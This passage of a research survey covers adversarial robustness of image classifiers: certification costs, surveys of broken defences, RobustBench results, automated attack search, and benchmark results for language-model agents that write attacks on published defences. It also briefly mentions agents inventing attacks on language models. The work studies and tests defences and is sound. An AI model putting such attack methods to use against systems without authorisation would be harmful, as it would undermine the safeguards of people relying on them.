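Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds of GPU time to certify one ImageNet picture. At that rate, all 50,000 test pictures would take about 1,500 hours, a figure that *RRISE* (2026) also gives. Denoising every copy adds to that time. Lei and colleagues measured 3 minutes and 52 seconds per ImageNet picture for the diffusion method with 10,000 copies, and 52 minutes for a version with several denoising steps and repeated votes, compared with six seconds for their own smaller network.

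A defender can certify a set of test pictures once and then use far fewer noisy copies for everyday predictions. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' system labelled an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds and was 65% accurate, but it abstained on 12% of the pictures, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can also cause abstentions within the certified radius by moving the picture to a point where the vote is nearly even. The certificate guarantees that the majority label stays the same within that radius, but not that a small sample will be enough to detect it.

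*RRISE* avoids most of the sampling by training a network to predict the outcome of the vote, then using a set of calibration pictures to correct for the network's errors. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also accepts a weaker, "marginal" guarantee to reduce the computation needed for each certificate. This guarantee holds on average over pictures like those used for calibration. A picture that an attacker has already altered isn't one of those, so the defender can't rely on a radius predicted for it.

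Other certificates need no sampling and have no failure probability. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network whose output can't change by more than its input does, measured in the l2 norm. The winning class's lead over the runner-up then gives a radius directly, as in the certificates for sparse codes. They scaled the network to more than a billion weights and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type at a radius of 1. But every layer has to obey the constraint, so the method can't protect an existing classifier.

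### How much a radius covers

An l2 radius of 1.0 covers changing one value in a picture from black to full brightness, or 1,000 values by eight brightness steps each. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes all of them equally, a radius of 0.5 covers only a third of one brightness step per value. Covering the l-infinity budget of 4/255 used in the tests of diffusion purifiers would require a radius of about 6.1, twice the largest in the tables.

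CIFAR-10 pictures are smaller, so the gap is narrower. The usual budget of 8/255 corresponds to a radius of 1.74, and Sun and colleagues certified 8.83% of test pictures at 1.75. DiffPure's 41.76% under the same l-infinity budget is an upper bound for a different system, so the two numbers aren't bounds on the same quantity. But the accuracy proved for this kind of defence is still far below the accuracy measured under attack.

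A better calculation from the same vote can't close this gap. Cohen and colleagues proved that for every perturbation longer than R, there is a classifier with the same vote shares whose prediction it would change. A larger guarantee would therefore need a larger majority, stronger noise or more information about the classifier.

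## How many published defences survive

Between 2017 and 2022, four surveys tested 41 defences against new attacks. Of these defences, 39 failed, although the surveys did not all use the same definition of failure.

### Four surveys

The first survey, Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), covered ten recent methods for detecting adversarial images. New attacks using loss functions designed for the detectors evaded all ten.

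Athalye and colleagues then examined the nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of them relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one in part. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training.

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen peer-reviewed defences from three leading conferences, each illustrating a different idea. When two defences seemed likely to fail in the same way, the team kept only one. They published results for every defence on their initial list.

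In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce and colleagues (2022) evaluated nine defences that run an optimisation for each new image, as some purifiers do. None was significantly more robust than an ordinary fixed network, and some weakened the network they were meant to protect.

| Survey | Defences chosen | Failed | What counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
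| Carlini and Wagner | Recent detectors | 10 of 10 | The attack fools the classifier and passes the detector |
| Athalye and colleagues | Uncertified white-box defences at ICLR 2018 | 7 of 9 | The claim fails under the defence's own threat model, in one case only partly |
| Tramèr and colleagues | Peer-reviewed defences, one for each idea | 13 of 13 | Accuracy falls well below the original claim |
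| Croce and colleagues | Defences that optimise for each picture | 9 of 9 | No significant gain over a fixed network |

The last criterion is the most useful for judging a front end. A system with 50% robust accuracy may owe all of it to an adversarially trained classifier inside, as ME-Net and k-winners-take-all showed. Tramèr and colleagues report that most of the thirteen defences added no robustness, because accuracy fell to that of a baseline model. They did not aim to reduce every defence to 0%, and they accept that some version of the underlying ideas might help.

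They report that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. All thirteen defences still failed, so an adaptive attack in a paper was a poor guide to whether its defence worked. The successful attacks were simpler than those the developers had tried, and used only well-known tools.

### Which defences get attacked

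These results don't establish a failure rate for all published defences. If one published defence in five were sound, all thirteen defences in a random sample would still fail about 5% of the time. These thirteen were also not chosen at random. Researchers look for defences that are prominent or seem suspicious, which probably raises the failure rate in the sample. Choosing papers that passed review at leading conferences may lower it.

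Sabre is a front end that filters and reconstructs images. It drew an attack after its developers claimed three times the robustness of the best existing defence and a leading security conference accepted the paper. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found clear signs of gradient masking and traced them to a bug in the test code. Correcting one line reduced robust accuracy to 0%. The developers then added a new component, but it contained a second bug, and changing one more line brought accuracy below the baseline.

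Researchers may never publish an attack on a defence that makes a modest claim. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. It also notes that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution. Published attacks therefore tend to cover several defences that fail in some new way, and a defence that would fail for a familiar reason can go untested for years.

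Many defences are also hard to test because their code no longer runs. To build a collection for testing, the same group searched ten years of online papers and found 1,652 that seemed to propose defences. They narrowed these down to 211 that were clearly defences, had public code and differed enough from each other. After a few hours of work on each, they could run the code for only 46. Most of the failures came from outdated software libraries or missing instructions, so they aren't evidence of whether the defences work. The four surveys covered 41 defences, a small fraction of the 1,652 papers, and for most of the rest we don't know whether the defence would survive an adaptive attack.

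### Adversarial training as the yardstick

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists robust networks that anyone can download. In the version of 22 May 2026, consulted in early December 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network has 73.71% robust accuracy with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. The best ImageNet network has 59.68% robust accuracy with a budget of 4/255, and 78.62% accuracy on clean images. Both use adversarial training. The newest entries date from 2024, so better networks may exist.

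These figures have risen slowly. TRADES, from 2019, scores 53.08% on CIFAR-10, and the best result rose about 21 points above that over five years. Part of the improvement came from training on extra images generated by diffusion models. A WideResNet-70-16 network reached 57.14% in 2020 without extra data and 70.69% in 2023 with diffusion-generated images, although other changes in training probably helped too. DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to clean the input, kept at most 41.76% under the same budget. So far, diffusion models seem to have improved robustness more as a source of training data than as a way to clean inputs.

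The tables also include two methods related to sparse codes and attractor networks. MeanSparse takes a trained network and removes small variations in its internal features. Its developers reported that it raised one leading CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%. RobustBench now lists the modified network at 68.94%, about two points below the original. All six MeanSparse networks it lists are less robust than the same networks without MeanSparse, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. RobustBench aims to record the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, so a stronger attack probably explains the drop from 72.08%.

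The other method, by Kang and colleagues (2021), adds a block that follows a differential equation whose stable equilibrium points act as attractors. It scores 64.20%, while the best ordinary WideResNet-70-16 from the same year scored 66.56%. The attractors therefore gave no visible advantage, though differences in training could have obscured a small one.

Few other defences of these kinds could enter the tables at all. RobustBench generally accepts a defence only if

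- its gradients are not zero,
- it uses no randomness when it classifies a picture, and
- it doesn't run an optimisation for each picture.

The first rule excludes the sign-only sparse front end, the second excludes DiffPure, and the third excludes an LCA, which minimises an objective for every input. The maintainers argue that defences of these types often only make gradient attacks harder, and they make an exception for defences with proofs. The rules make AutoAttack a fairly reliable test for the networks that remain, but they also mean that a front end's absence from the leaderboard is not evidence against it.

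A recent re-measurement supports RobustBench's listed figures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports AutoAttack results on 1,000 ImageNet images for a supplementary set of seventeen listed networks. For the eleven that did worst under PGD, the results were all within two points of RobustBench's values. However, the test repeated the same attack and did not search for a better one.

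### Searching for attacks automatically

Most defences will never be properly tested if testing one takes weeks of expert work. Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences.

In 2021, Yao and colleagues built a program that automates part of the work of designing adaptive attacks. It first replaces or removes the layers that obstruct an attack. It then tries 64 combinations of attack, loss and settings on 100 images, discards the weakest three-quarters, and repeats the comparison on more images until one combination remains. The next attack in the sequence concentrates on the images that survived the first. For most of the 24 networks, the search took between 40 minutes and 17 hours on one graphics card.

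Several older front ends did badly even against attacks with a budget of 4/255, half the usual one for CIFAR-10. Accuracy under attack was 1.96% for thermometer encoding, 0.11% for a defence based on JPEG compression, and 12.14% for a set of image transformations. An early adversarially trained network kept 44.69%.

Tramèr and colleagues had beaten k-winners-take-all by estimating the average slope from many random points. When Yao and colleagues removed that method from their program's options, the program still found a different attack. It left an adversarially trained version of the defence with 2.31% accuracy, compared with 0.16% under the attack designed by hand.

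But the program's results depended heavily on how much computation it could use. With the normal time limit and perturbations of up to 4/255, it reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all with adversarial training to 63.56%, only slightly below the 64.91% under AutoAttack. With a limit of 30 seconds per picture, accuracy fell to 17.70%. The search and the final attack together took about 64 hours. Someone who didn't already suspect this defence could easily have stopped after the 63.56% result.

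### AI agents as attackers

Yao and colleagues built a program that could only recombine methods people had put into it. They thought that inventing a truly new attack could not be fully automated. An AI agent built on a language model has more freedom, because it can read a defence's code, write an attack, then run and revise it.

*AutoAdvExBench* tests this ability. It contains 51 implementations of defences from the 46 papers whose code ran, and 24 simpler ones from a course on testing robustness. The agent receives a defence and 1,000 pictures, and has to return the pictures altered by no more than a stated amount. The agent breaks the defence if accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half the accuracy on the clean ones. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) give these success rates in the version of the paper presented at the ICML conference.

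| Attacker | Course exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two models did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many of the real defences. The exercises use the same ideas as published defences, in code written to be easy to analyse, so much of the difficulty of breaking real defences seems to come from their code.

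An earlier version of the paper shows where the agents got stuck. It divided the work into four steps, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code at the time, got this far with the 51 implementations:

| Step | Completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defence correctly on a picture | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make an iterative attack work | 11 |

Of the 40 failures, 20 came at the first step, before the agent had begun its attack. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. Once an agent had a working defence, masked gradients were an obstacle. When the last step failed, the agent never correctly identified a way round them.

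The other 63% of the real defences aren't necessarily robust, but some may be sound by this criterion, so we shouldn't expect even a perfect attacker to break all of them. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench would not count as broken, because it keeps 79% of its clean accuracy under attack, while DiffPure would count as broken, because it keeps only 45% under the exact-gradient attack. The criterion differs from those of the four surveys, since a defence can keep more than half of its accuracy and still fall far short of its developers' claim.

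No scores for 2026 models seem to have been published. In March 2026 the benchmark's page of recorded attempts, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, listed nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the 37% is best read as a minimum. Running unfamiliar code and repairing old libraries are general programming tasks, so an agent that was better at programming would probably break more of these defences even if it knew nothing new about adversarial images.

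There is also evidence that AI agents can now do some of the work of inventing attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new white-box attack algorithms that outperformed the best published ones. The targets were language models, where the attacker changes words instead of pixels, so the result may not carry over to image defences.

### What cheap testing would change

In the earlier version of *AutoAdvExBench*, language model fees were between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. At that price, developers could have several agents attack a defence before submitting the paper, and publish the attack code with their own tests. This might have exposed Sabre's one-line bug before the paper appeared.

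Reviewers would gain even more, because a successful attack is easy to check. They can run the defence on the altered pictures, count the errors and confirm that no change exceeds the budget, without trusting the agent or knowing how it found the pictures. A failed attack should count for much less, especially if the agent never got a useful gradient, so a reviewer would need to see the agent's record of the attempt as well as the final accuracy.

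If attacks took little effort, researchers could also reduce the selection problem by testing every new defence whose code runs, instead of choosing the most prominent or suspicious ones. Conferences would have to require working code, since defences that are hard to install could otherwise go untested.

If one agent became the standard test, however, developers might adjust their defences until that agent could no longer break them. RobustBench's maintainers have this worry about AutoAttack, and invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks on any listed network. A defence that has passed an automated test would likewise need continued testing, preferably by agents and people its developers did not choose.
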